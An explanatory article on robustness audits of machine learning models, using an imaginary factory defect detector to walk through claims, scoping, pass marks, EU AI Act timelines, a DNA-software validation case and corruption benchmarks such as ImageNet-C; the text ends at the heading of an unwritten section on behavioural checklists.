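# Robustness audits of machine learning models: how tools find and report failure modes, and who fixes them

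## What is a robustness audit, and how does it differ from a test?

A robustness audit is a structured assessment of whether the available evidence supports a claim that an AI system will keep working when its inputs or operating conditions change. The system might be a chatbot or a tool that sorts photographs of steel by type of defect. It contains a machine learning model, a program that engineers produce by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Auditors may run tests on the system, but they also examine its logs, its documentation and the data used to develop it. They then give a verdict and state its scope.

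### Why accuracy on a test set is not enough

Engineers usually split their examples at random into three parts. They fit the model on the first, compare variants on the second, and keep the third, the held-out test set, untouched until the end. Accuracy on the test set is a fair estimate of how often the model will be right on new data, provided the new data arise in the same way as the old. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical study of robustness, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) stress that the estimate does not transfer to new settings. They discuss a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by detecting hooks at the edges of the images. A random split puts the same hooks in the test set, so the score stays high. Another model graded diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development, but could not grade many of the images from clinics in Thailand,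 where the lighting was poor.

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, trained a classifier to tell six kinds of steel surface defect apart, and it got 268 of 270 held-out images right (99.26%). They then degraded the same images by computer with a mixture of blur, brightness changes and random noise. Accuracy fell by an amount that nobody could have predicted from the original score, to 87.78% at the mildest of three settings (a blur radius of 0.6 pixels), 38.52% at the middle setting (1.2 pixels) and 33.70% at the strongest (1.8 pixels).

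Scores can also drop without any artificial damage to the data. In *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025), models for inspecting used parts did best on a random split, and their scores fell and became more erratic as the test data differed more from the training data. A higher starting score doesn't guarantee a smaller drop. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) disturbed the work of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) and found that better-performing agents sometimes lost much more than weaker ones.

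### The basic terms

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep its behaviour acceptable when inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. The words "in stated ways" carry most of the weight. People call a coffee machine robust and leave it at that, but Freiesleben and Grote argue that the bare word is too vague to check. Their definition asks for a target (what should stay stable, usually performance in use), a modifier (what changes), a domain (how far it may change) and a tolerance (how much the target may move). In symbols, the target T is robust if

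d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every change m in the domain,

where Tₘ is the target after the change m, d measures the distance between the two, and α is the tolerance. "For every" is a demanding phrase, since a tester only ever tries some of the changes.

A perturbation is a controlled change that a tester makes to an input, such as blur, noise or a reworded sentence. A distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (2023) gives the simple example of training on sharp images and testing on blurry ones, but notes that in many other cases the cause of a shift is hard to identify. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes possible causes in the manufacture of aero-engine blades, including the production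 line itself, the imaging conditions, the pose of the blade and the background of its surface.

In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) use "adversarial robustness" for stability against deliberate changes that aim to mislead a model, and "non-adversarial robustness" for stability against all other changes, such as sensor noise or weather. Distribution shift can occur in both settings. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make the model err. A threat model is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do, for instance that the attacker can change each pixel by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255.

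How much adversarial robustness a system needs depends on where it runs. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that human judgement also fails against a clever enough adversary, and that safety depends on whether such an attack is likely where the system is used. Keeping attackers away from the system is another defence, which seems reasonable for a camera inside a locked factory but much less reassuring for a public website.

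A slice is a subset of the data, such as night-time photographs, whose members share a feature. A failure mode is a describable group of inputs or conditions on which the system falls below the required standard. One wrong answer isn't a failure mode, though it may be the first sign of one. For example, *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that can read images in the role of factory inspection assistants. One model described exposed, frayed copper wires when asked neutrally whether a cable had defects, but reported no major defects when asked to confirm that the same cable had none. If the model does this across many cables, the failure mode is "defective parts, when the inspector's question assumes that nothing is wrong".

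### The parts of a robustness claim

An audit needs something definite to check. A robustness claim is a statement that a named system will keep a stated level of performance under stated conditions, and a factory might make this one:

> The defect detector on this production line will still find at least 90% of defects when its input images are blurred by a radius of up to 1.2 pixels.

The claim names a system (the detector on this line), a behaviour (finding defects), a condition (blur up to a stated level) and an acceptance criterion (the result a test must reach for the claim to count as met, here at least 90%). The figures are illustrative, but each part is needed, and measurements show what goes wrong when one is missing.

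Whether a system is robust to noise can depend on where the noise enters, which is why the factory's claim refers to the images that reach the detector. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026) describes a two-stage pipeline in which one model screens photographs and a second assesses the damage. When only the first stage's images were corrupted, the second stage's results remained stable because it still received clean images. When sensor noise reached the second stage, its F1 score, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.893 to 0.569.

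The level of blur matters just as much. *UniSpector* (2026) presents a system that recognises defects using reference images, and tests it by blurring only those references. Performance barely changed at blur levels up to 1.5 (the standard deviation of the blur filter), with a slight improvement at 0.5, and clearly degraded beyond 2.0.

The acceptance criterion can make a claim look stricter than it is. Suppose hairline cracks make up a tenth of all defects, and on blurred images the detector finds half of them and 95% of everything else. Overall it finds 90.5%, so the claim holds even though the factory ships half of its cracked parts. A careful claim therefore makes clear whether the 90% applies to all defects together or to each slice.

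It should also limit false alarms, because a detector can find every defect by flagging every part. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a study from the car-parts maker Valeo and the chipmaker Intel, reports the share of good parts that a detector passes when it misses no more than 2% of bad ones. On a dataset of real production parts, a detector called RD4AD scored 84.7 on the usual academic scale, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, but it passed only 20.1% of the good parts under the 2% limit.

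### What an audit adds to a test

A robustness test applies a defined change and records the result, for example that the detector found 93% of defects at a blur radius of 1.2 pixels. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors the broader task of judging whether all the evidence is adequate for the robustness claim, and stating the scope and limits of that judgement. The evidence includes test results, monitoring outputs, logs and development records.

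The steel experiment is a good test with documented settings, but an auditor would have to reject it if the factory offered it in support of its claim. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya applied blur, brightness change and noise independently, each with a probability of 0.7. About a third of the images therefore got all three, and the results don't show how much of the performance loss came from blur. The dataset contains no defect-free steel, so the experiment measures whether the classifier names a defect correctly, not whether it can tell that a defect is present. The researchers also set no acceptance criterion; they write that whether 87.78% is good enough depends on the consequences of false acceptances and false rejections in a given application. They call the experiment a stress test and don't offer it as evidence of robustness in a factory.

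So this evidence doesn't settle the factory's claim. Unlike a test, which always returns a number, an audit can conclude that the answer isn't known yet, and that may be its most useful result.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points out that finding one failure mode proves a model is not robust, but passing a targeted set of tests does not certify that it is. An auditor who finds no failures still has to ask what the tests did not cover.

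Auditing is also separate from repair. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish testing an unchanged model against a standard from the methods engineers use to make a model more robust. If the detector fails and the engineers retrain it on blurred images, they have a new model, and the earlier test results no longer apply to it.

Some sources use "audit" more narrowly. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses it to mean a search for the worst cases within a threat model, on the grounds that an average such as "90% robust accuracy" gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, describes audits as probing a system and measuring its outputs without direct access to its internals. Both activities can supply evidence for an audit in the broad sense,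 but neither includes everything an auditor would need to assess the factory's claim.

### Why evidence about one condition does not carry over to another

An image classifier that handles one kind of corruption well may handle another badly. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compares ordinary image classifiers with ones trained with adversarial examples. At a medium training strength, accuracy rose from 55.78% to 77.91% under Gaussian blur but fell from 55.34% to 41.95% under changed contrast. An older study, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), also found that such training helped with blur. On the most severe contrast change, however, the adversarially trained model was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. Someone who tested only on blur would have chosen the wrong model for a site with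 bad contrast.

A model's performance under simulated changes is also an uncertain guide to its performance under real ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to synthetic shifts often behaves differently from robustness to natural ones. In experiments by Baitieva and colleagues, RD4AD's score fell much further under simulated disturbances (from 90.7 to 48.6, slightly worse than guessing) than under real changes of lighting, background and camera angle (from 80.7 to 77.0). The two results come from different datasets, so the comparison is rough.

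A test can also overstate a model's robustness. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) observe in *LAION-C* that the huge web image collections now used to train vision models already contain blur and compression artefacts. A high score on a blur test may then show only that the model was trained on blurred images. That is useful if the claim being checked is about blur, but it tells an auditor little about other conditions.

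One kind of test probably can't stand in for many, though there is some evidence that it could. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that different types of perturbation have similar effects on language-model benchmarks, as if each were just another source of noise. But those perturbations leave the meaning of the task intact, whereas *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* also tampered with the evidence that its agents worked from. That cut their task accuracy by 21.73% on average but changed a measure of how reliably they went through the process by only 1.23%. Until someone shows that two conditions have similar effects on the system being audited, an auditor does better to treat robustness to each as a separate claim.

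### Who takes part, and what they can see

Engineers build the system, run most of the tests and make the repairs. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better name for a product team's checks of its own work. An internal auditor works for the same organisation but not on the team that built the system. An external auditor comes from outside the organisation, whether the organisation hires the auditor, a regulator appoints one, or the auditor acts without an invitation.

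The conclusions an auditor can draw depend partly on what they can access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal computations. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as documents, data, code and logs.

### Where the practice came from

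Software engineers were testing for robustness well before machine learning was in wide use. By their standard definition, a program is robust if it functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. In the 1990s, the Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University tested operating systems for this, and some crashed completely. A crash is hard to dispute as a failure, but a classifier given a blurred image still returns a label, so someone has to decide beforehand how many wrong labels are too many.

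Robustness audits also grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples. Papers by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 showed that changes too small for people to notice could make standard image models err. By 2018, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had built a benchmark for ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, which gave researchers a common way to measure robustness to non-adversarial changes.

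Auditing grew out of separate work by researchers and journalists who examined how algorithms that affect the public behave. Members of the Marquand House Collective, the eleven experts who wrote *Auditing AI* (2026), coined the term "algorithm audit" in 2014, according to the bookseller Allstora's page for the book. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a five-stage process for audits inside companies. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act has since added legal pressure by requiring high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness, though it doesn't specify how to audit for it.

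Research on how to measure robustness and research on how to organise audits have only recently been brought together. When Owotogbe, Nasiri and their co-authors reviewed both for their study of audit requirements, they found no consolidated list of what a robustness audit must include. They drew 43 requirements from 74 studies and put them to 128 practitioners, who supported all of them and prompted one more, on components that outside suppliers control. Nobody has yet measured how well the list works in a real audit.

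## What does an audit of a deployed model involve, from scope to sign-off?

An audit starts with a claim about the model. In their study of audit requirements, Owotogbe and colleagues advise auditors to settle the claim, the system boundary, their access and the decision criteria before they choose any test. Otherwise, a team that already owns a tool for blurring images will tend to test blur, whether or not blur causes failures on its production line. The example here is the imaginary factory's claim that its detector will still find at least 90% of defects at a blur radius of up to 1.2 pixels. Most of the audit steps come from the study's requirements.

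### Fixing the boundary, the disturbances and the access

The detector consists of a camera that takes a picture, software that crops and resizes it, a model that scores it, a threshold that turns the score into "accept" or "reject", and an arm that pushes the rejects off the belt. The auditor has to decide which of these the claim covers. If it covers only the model, a fault in the resizing software lies outside the audit, and the factory learns little about its line from a pass. Because the claim is about finding defects, a sensible scope runs from the camera to the accept-or-reject signal and leaves out the arm. The auditor also records the versions of the model and software and the camera settings, because the verdict will apply only to those.

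The auditor next lists the disturbances to test. Blur has several causes. A vibrating camera can smear an image in one direction, while a badly focused lens softens it in every direction. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a tool from the French research programme Confiance.ai that simulates vibration, changes of focus and failed sensor pixels separately. If a claim gives only a radius, the auditor should ask the factory which kind of blur it means. People who know the production line should help with the list. An operator may know, for example, that the lens fogs up on cold mornings, which nobody would guess from the test images.

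The auditor needs a reason for each exclusion from the scope. They might exclude deliberate attacks after confirming that the camera's computer has no outside connection. They might exclude changes in lighting simply because the claim doesn't mention them, but the report then has to state that nobody assessed lighting. Even a lack of time or money can justify an exclusion if the auditor narrows the conclusion to match.

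The scope should include some side effects that the claim omits. If engineers make the detector more sensitive so that it catches blurred defects, it will probably reject more good parts too. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to identify which other properties might get worse, measure them before and after the change, and account for any loss in the conclusion.

The auditor and the factory then agree in writing what the auditor may inspect, for how long, and how any restriction limits the conclusion. If the factory bought its model from a supplier that won't reveal the weights or the training data, the auditor can still run images through the detector, but can't check whether the supplier trained it on the same images. Owotogbe and colleagues added their 44th requirement for cases like this, after two practitioners pointed out the gap. It requires auditors to identify the outside models,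 data, software and services that a system depends on, assess how a failure or change in each could affect the system, and state what they couldn't examine. A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, helps auditors identify these dependencies. It won't help much if the supplier can update the model remotely without telling anyone, so the factory also needs the supplier to promise notice of updates.

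### Checking the data, running the tests and tracing failures

Before testing, the auditor checks that the images include every type of defect the claim covers, with enough examples of each to support a conclusion. The auditor also traces where the images came from and who has processed them since, and looks for duplicates, corrupted files, wrong labels and images used to train the model.

Labels are likely to be the hardest thing to get when auditing a deployed detector. The factory's logs show which parts the detector rejected, and inspectors will have confirmed many of those as defective, but the defective parts it missed were shipped as good. The defects in a test set built from the logs would therefore mostly be ones the detector can find, and its score would be too high. To avoid this, someone has to inspect a random sample of accepted parts by hand. They should examine the parts themselves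 rather than photographs, because a blurred photograph can hide the same crack from both a person and the model.

The test can be fairly simple. In Awadid and Robert's procedure, an engineer measures the model's performance on unaltered images, measures it again after applying the chosen perturbation, and compares the difference with a limit the team set beforehand. The auditor records the tool, its version and its settings, and explains any changes from the defaults, so that someone else can repeat the test.

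Suppose the detector finds only 84% of defects at a radius of 1.2 pixels. The model is the obvious suspect, but one of the practitioners whom Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed remarked that failures are "rarely isolated to the model". An auditor can work through the system one part at a time:

- **Data.** Re-examine the missed parts. If a tenth of them turn out to have no defect, the labels caused some of the shortfall.
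- **Surrounding software.** Feed the same images straight to the model, bypassing the line's cropping and resizing. If the model now finds the defects, the resizing step may be adding blur of its own.
- **Model.** If the misses remain, compare the cases that the model gets right and wrong. It may have learned to rely on crisp edges, which blur removes.

Tools that highlight the pixels behind a model's decision can suggest where to look for the cause of a failure. Owotogbe and colleagues warn against treating these highlights as proof, because such explanations can be unstable or misleading. Changing one component and checking whether the failure disappears gives better evidence. If the auditor can't test some combination of parts, perhaps because the supplier has sealed the software, the report should list that combination as unchecked. Engineers then make the repair.

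### What sets the pass mark

The factory's 90% has to come from somewhere, and the best place is the harm that a missed defect does. Suppose the factory makes N parts a day, a share p of them are defective, and a later check catches a share c of the defects that the detector misses. If the factory can tolerate at most E defective parts a day reaching customers, the share r that the detector must find is

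r ≥ 1 − E / (N × p × (1 − c)).

With 10,000 parts a day, 1% of them defective, a later check that catches half of the misses, and a limit of five bad parts a day, r is 0.9. An auditor can then examine the pass mark by checking the numbers behind it, any of which could be wrong. If a bad batch of steel doubles the defect rate to 2%, the detector has to find 95% of the defective parts. Cracks that could injure someone would need a much lower E than scratches, and therefore a separate pass mark.

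Awadid and Robert instead express the requirement as the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour at a given intensity of perturbation. The two forms can give different results. A detector that finds 70% of defects in sharp images and 68% in blurred ones is very stable but finds too few defects for this factory. One that drops from 99% to 91% is much less stable but still meets the claim. A fixed minimum seems better for a claim about what reaches customers.

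The factory has to set the pass mark, whatever its form, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it can always find a reason to accept a lower score, such as 87%. In Awadid and Robert's procedure, if the change slightly exceeds the limit, the tester reduces the perturbation until the model is back within it. That is a good way to learn that the detector copes with blur up to, say, 1.0 pixels, but the original claim about 1.2 pixels has still failed. Confiance.ai tried the process on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection. The results are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well it worked.

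### Verdict, sign-off and reassessment

An auditor often has to combine different kinds of evidence to reach a verdict. Suppose the detector finds 92% of defects under simulated blur, but hand inspection of accepted parts suggests that it found only about 80% on days when the camera was vibrating. The inspection bears more directly on the claim, so averaging the two figures would make no sense, and the auditor can't call the claim supported until someone explains the difference. The audit plan should set in advance how much weight each method gets, because once the results are in, the factory will prefer one of them.

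The report then states the verdict, the evidence for it, and the system, data and conditions to which it applies. Sign-off also requires a decision on whether the factory may keep using the detector. Owotogbe and colleagues want the organisation to name the people who investigate a problem, decide on the correction, approve continued use and inform anyone affected. A quality manager might allow a detector that finds 84% to stay in use for a month, provided that inspectors meanwhile check every part by hand. The problem stays on the record until someone resolves or formally accepts it.

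An audit's verdict can also become outdated, so Owotogbe and colleagues call for reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, such as retraining, a new deployment setting, a failure in use or a newly discovered attack. One of their practitioners cautioned against reassessing after every minor change, and they settled on changes that could materially affect the claim. For the detector, these might include a new model version, a different lens, a new type of part or a customer returning a cracked part.

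Monitoring can supply another trigger. The factory can measure the sharpness of incoming images without knowing which parts are defective. If blur passes 1.2 pixels, the detector is operating outside the conditions the audit covered, even if nobody has noticed a missed defect. Someone should check the alert before concluding that performance has dropped, because a smoother type of steel could also make the images look less sharp. This check requires logs of inputs, outputs, settings and model versions.

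### How much support the requirements have

Owotogbe and colleagues based their list on 74 studies selected from 2,890 records. The 128 practitioners then rated each of the 43 original requirements from 1 to 5, and 81.20% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". The researchers counted 41 of the 43 requirements as strongly supported, meaning that each had a median rating of at least 4 and at least 75% of respondents agreed with it. The 44th requirement was added too late to be rated.

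The two items that fell short of the threshold were prioritising stakeholders by risk (71.88%) and addressing weaknesses through changes in training (73.44%). Independent review narrowly passed at 75.78%, with a fifth of respondents neutral. Standardised metrics drew the most disagreement (10.94%), although 82.81% were in favour. Compatibility between audit tools and the organisation's existing systems scored highest (88.28%).

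The written comments are more critical than the scores. One respondent warned against "over-burdening low risk systems", and another proposed different tiers of requirement for different levels of risk. Several doubted that a valid audit needs mature automated pipelines for releasing and monitoring models. Others thought that dashboards should be optional, or at least never replace documented evidence. One complained of "a conflation of auditing with engineering", and the complaint has some merit. In the paper's summary of the ratings, audits "should apply" the training methods, whereas in the final list auditors only assess whether those methods worked. Respondents also pointed out overlaps between requirements, but the researchers clarified the wording rather than merging or dropping any. A small factory therefore faces a long list with little guidance on how to shorten it.

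The survey is weak evidence that the list is right. The researchers invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn, and 143 (8.31%) replied. Of the 128 whose answers they kept, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Only about a third had taken part in robustness auditing or assessment specifically. Statements such as that an audit should check the quality of its data are also hard to disagree with, and the researchers acknowledge that the appeal of such statements may have raised the scores. A better test would be to give several auditors the same system, some with the list and some without, and compare their conclusions. The researchers suggest something similar as future work, along with trials in real audits.

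### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no numerical threshold, so the choice is left to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of products and of critical infrastructure, and tools for hiring or credit scoring, among high-risk uses. The factory's detector probably isn't high-risk, since it inspects products but isn't part of them. It could become high-risk if the same camera also had to stop a press when a worker's hand came too close.

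Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules.

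Late standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Commission has requested standards on robustness and other subjects from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, according to its *General FAQ*. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

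It isn't clear which document will cover robustness. An early entry for *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, puts accuracy and robustness together in Part 2. But StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry gives the subject of Part 2 as transparency, and DIN has a separate Part 4 on accuracy, which began in August 2026. Work on cybersecurity is further along, and a draft standard, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), went out for comment in May. It is also not yet known whether the robustness standard will contain any numerical thresholds.

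The international standards on the robustness of neural networks (the type of model behind most image classifiers), the ISO/IEC 24029 series, seem to be about methods. The stated scope of the first part, published in Europe as CEN/CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), is to give background on existing ways to assess robustness. The second part, which Europe is adopting as CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour. Neither scope includes a minimum score. In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. It lists qualities such as reliability, safety and resilience, and organisations decide how much of each is enough.

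There is a good case for not fixing a pass mark in the rules. An error rate that is tolerable when checking panels for scratches would be unacceptable in a surgical robot, and Owotogbe and colleagues advise standards bodies against imposing a single test, metric or threshold. But a provider may then pick whatever number it can reach, or none at all, and an outside check may not prevent this. For some high-risk systems, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses compliance, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says it does so largely by examining documents and procedures. If the rules don't require those documents to state a pass mark, the assessor can easily overlook that it is missing.

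### How an audit can meet a standard and still be inadequate

Many American forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA from crime scenes. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect didn't. Before using the software on real cases, a laboratory must carry out a validation study, which is in effect an audit. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for these studies, and at least one federal court has counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results.

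In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined five public validation reports from four laboratories, totaling more than 280 pages. They listed every action the standard requires of a laboratory with the word "shall", interpreted each requirement as permissively as they could, and found that all five reports complied. They then used the standard and its factsheet to work out what a validation study was supposed to achieve, and compared this with what the laboratories had done.

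The shortfalls range from scope to reporting. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can badly distort the result. Two laboratories entered the true number in their main accuracy tests, so those tests left out the analyst's errors. This was a serious omission, because in a New York study that used analysts' estimates, the estimates were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. A factory audit that covered only the model would make the same mistake.

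None of the laboratories set a specific pass mark; they wrote that likelihood ratios for true contributors should be "high", without giving a figure. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly implicated a non-contributor up to 1.3% of the time and missed a true contributor up to 16% of the time. The report describes these results as expected, but nobody had written down an expectation beforehand, so almost any result could have met it. One New York report describes its false positives as "not a failure" of the software. The amount of testing also varied widely. To check whether repeated runs gave the same answer, Maryland used a single four-person sample, while New York used eight samples with two to five contributors.

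The most damaging gap is that none of the five studies used the failures it observed to set limits on the range of DNA profiles for which the software should be used. According to the factsheet, validation should establish the range on which the software works, and federal courts have excluded results from samples outside a laboratory's validated range. Some of the studies relied on trained analysts to notice bad results in practice but hadn't tested whether analysts could.

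Jin and colleagues trace much of this to the wording of the standard. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of wrong estimates, and a laboratory can do either in a sentence or two. Tests must be "sufficient", but the laboratory doesn't have to explain what would be sufficient. Accuracy and user input come under separate requirements, so a laboratory can address each without measuring how one affects the other.

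The study shows what the standard allows, but gives less evidence of how often laboratories take advantage of it. All five reports concern the same product, STRmix, which 91 American laboratories use, according to its developers. Three of the reports are older than the standard, and only Maryland claims in its report to comply with it. A strict assessor might have failed some of them. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, so they know it unusually well but may not be neutral. However, the quotations and figures come from the laboratories' own reports, and it is hard to see how a study with no stated pass mark could have failed.

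Jin and colleagues don't think a standard has to fix the threshold itself. It can require the laboratory to state one precisely enough that a result could contradict it, and to name the range of samples it intends to analyse. The 44 requirements would benefit from the same treatment, since they include phrases such as "sufficiently cover" and "where relevant". The factory could comply with a rule to "address blur" by blurring twenty photographs. A stricter rule would require it to write down, before the first test, the type and range of blur, the share of defects the detector must find and the number of parts to be tested. The factory would then have to stop relying on the detector wherever it fell short.

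## How do tools choose which tests to run?

A factory that has to write down its tests in advance can usually start from a ready-made list, because most tools come with one. A perturbation suite damages the inputs in a fixed set of ways, a behavioural checklist tests the model on one skill at a time, and an attack suite searches for small changes that make the model err. Some tools instead look for failures that nobody listed, or let an AI agent pick each test after seeing earlier results. The lists support different claims, so the auditor has to find one that fits the claim being tested, and the tool that is easiest to find often doesn't. Most of the 28 open-source tools that Owotogbe and colleagues catalogued deal with deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) and with attacks on their inputs, and fewer support language models.

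### Perturbation suites

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the pattern with ImageNet-C, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs that damage the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The programs apply 15 types of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 damaged versions of each image. The tester runs the model on all of them without retraining it. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask engineers not to train on these corruptions, because the aim is to measure how well a model handles damage that wasn't in its training data.

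Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides an object, for example, while a change of brightness usually doesn't. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a baseline. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions.

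Suppose a suite contained only blur and brightness. On blur, the model's error rates are 30%, 35%, 45%, 55% and 60%, which add up to 225, and AlexNet's add up to 300. The corruption error for blur is 225/300, or 75%. On brightness the sums are 150 and 250, which gives 60%. The mCE is the average of the two, 67.5%, so the model makes roughly two thirds as many errors as AlexNet.

A model can get a low mCE just by making few errors on clean images, even if corruption raises its error rate sharply. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which subtracts the clean error rate from each term before dividing. If the model's clean error is 20% and AlexNet's is 40%, the subtractions on blur leave 125 for the model and 100 for AlexNet, a relative corruption error of 125%. The model still makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on blurred images, but blur raises its error rate more.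 Similarly, ResNet-50, a later network, had an mCE of 76.7%, yet relative robustness had barely changed since AlexNet.

For a claim such as the factory's 90%, the plain error rate at each level of blur is more useful than either average. The mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% on brightness and 89% on frosted-glass blur. A factory with a vibrating camera and no snow has no reason to average over weather and blur.

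### How to match the severity to the site

ImageNet-C sets its own scale of five severities, and level 3 doesn't correspond to any particular camera, so an auditor has to relate the levels to the conditions where the system runs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in photographs of crowds, shows one way to do this. It identified two measures of appearance that separate real photographs of rain from clear ones, and two more for snow. It then adjusted its simulated weather until every severity fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs on those measures.

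They also scale the corruptions to the typical distance between heads in each picture. The factory could borrow both ideas. It could measure the sharpness of a month's production images and pick blur radii that cover the same range. It could also compare the radius with the width of the narrowest crack that matters, because a blur that leaves a dent clearly visible may erase a crack two pixels wide.

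Testers can also change the real camera's settings or surroundings. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes studies that vary physical conditions such as exposure time, illumination or temperature. These studies record the cause of the image degradation, but they often lack a shared severity scale, so results are hard to compare between datasets. The missing scale hardly matters to a single factory, where someone can turn the focus ring by a known amount and photograph the same parts again.

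Testing a corruption at one severity isn't enough. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested models at seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption and found that their ranking could change from one level to another, which an overall average doesn't show. A claim about blur "up to 1.2 pixels" therefore needs tests at several radii up to that limit.

*CrowdCC* found little evidence that testers could save time by letting a few corruptions stand in for the rest. It compared how much each corruption harmed the counting models, and only one of 253 pairs of corruptions had a correlation above 0.90. That pair, lens flare and haze, came from different families, so keeping only one corruption per family would have removed tests that were not redundant.

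### Whether simulated damage predicts real damage

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to synthetic changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, and that training on more diverse data was the only approach that helped against several natural shifts.

Later work on street scenes is more favourable to simulated corruptions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) looked at models that label every pixel of a picture with a category such as road or pedestrian. It compared their scores under simulated corruptions at severity 3 with their scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in bad conditions. The average score over all corruptions correlated very strongly with the ACDC score, although some individual corruptions were poor substitutes. The paper concludes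 that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Simulated fog imitates real fog, but the natural shifts in the 2020 study included newly collected photographs and unusual viewpoints, which no blur or noise filter imitates. Simulation probably works best when the real problem is one the suite's makers anticipated.

A strong correlation means that models which do well on simulated damage tend to do well on real damage, which helps a buyer choose between two detectors. But it doesn't settle the factory's claim, because it doesn't tell the buyer whether the better detector finds 90% of defects on a vibrating line or only 80%. *Failure or Drift?* (2026), a study of software that tracks a moving camera and maps its surroundings, checks whether simulated and real corruptions lead to the same kinds of failure and put methods in the same order,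 but doesn't expect the sizes of the errors to match. The *CrowdCC* team likewise warns that realistic-looking rain doesn't guarantee realistic rankings. The factory should therefore test some photographs with real blur too, even if it can collect only a few hundred.

### Behavioural checklists

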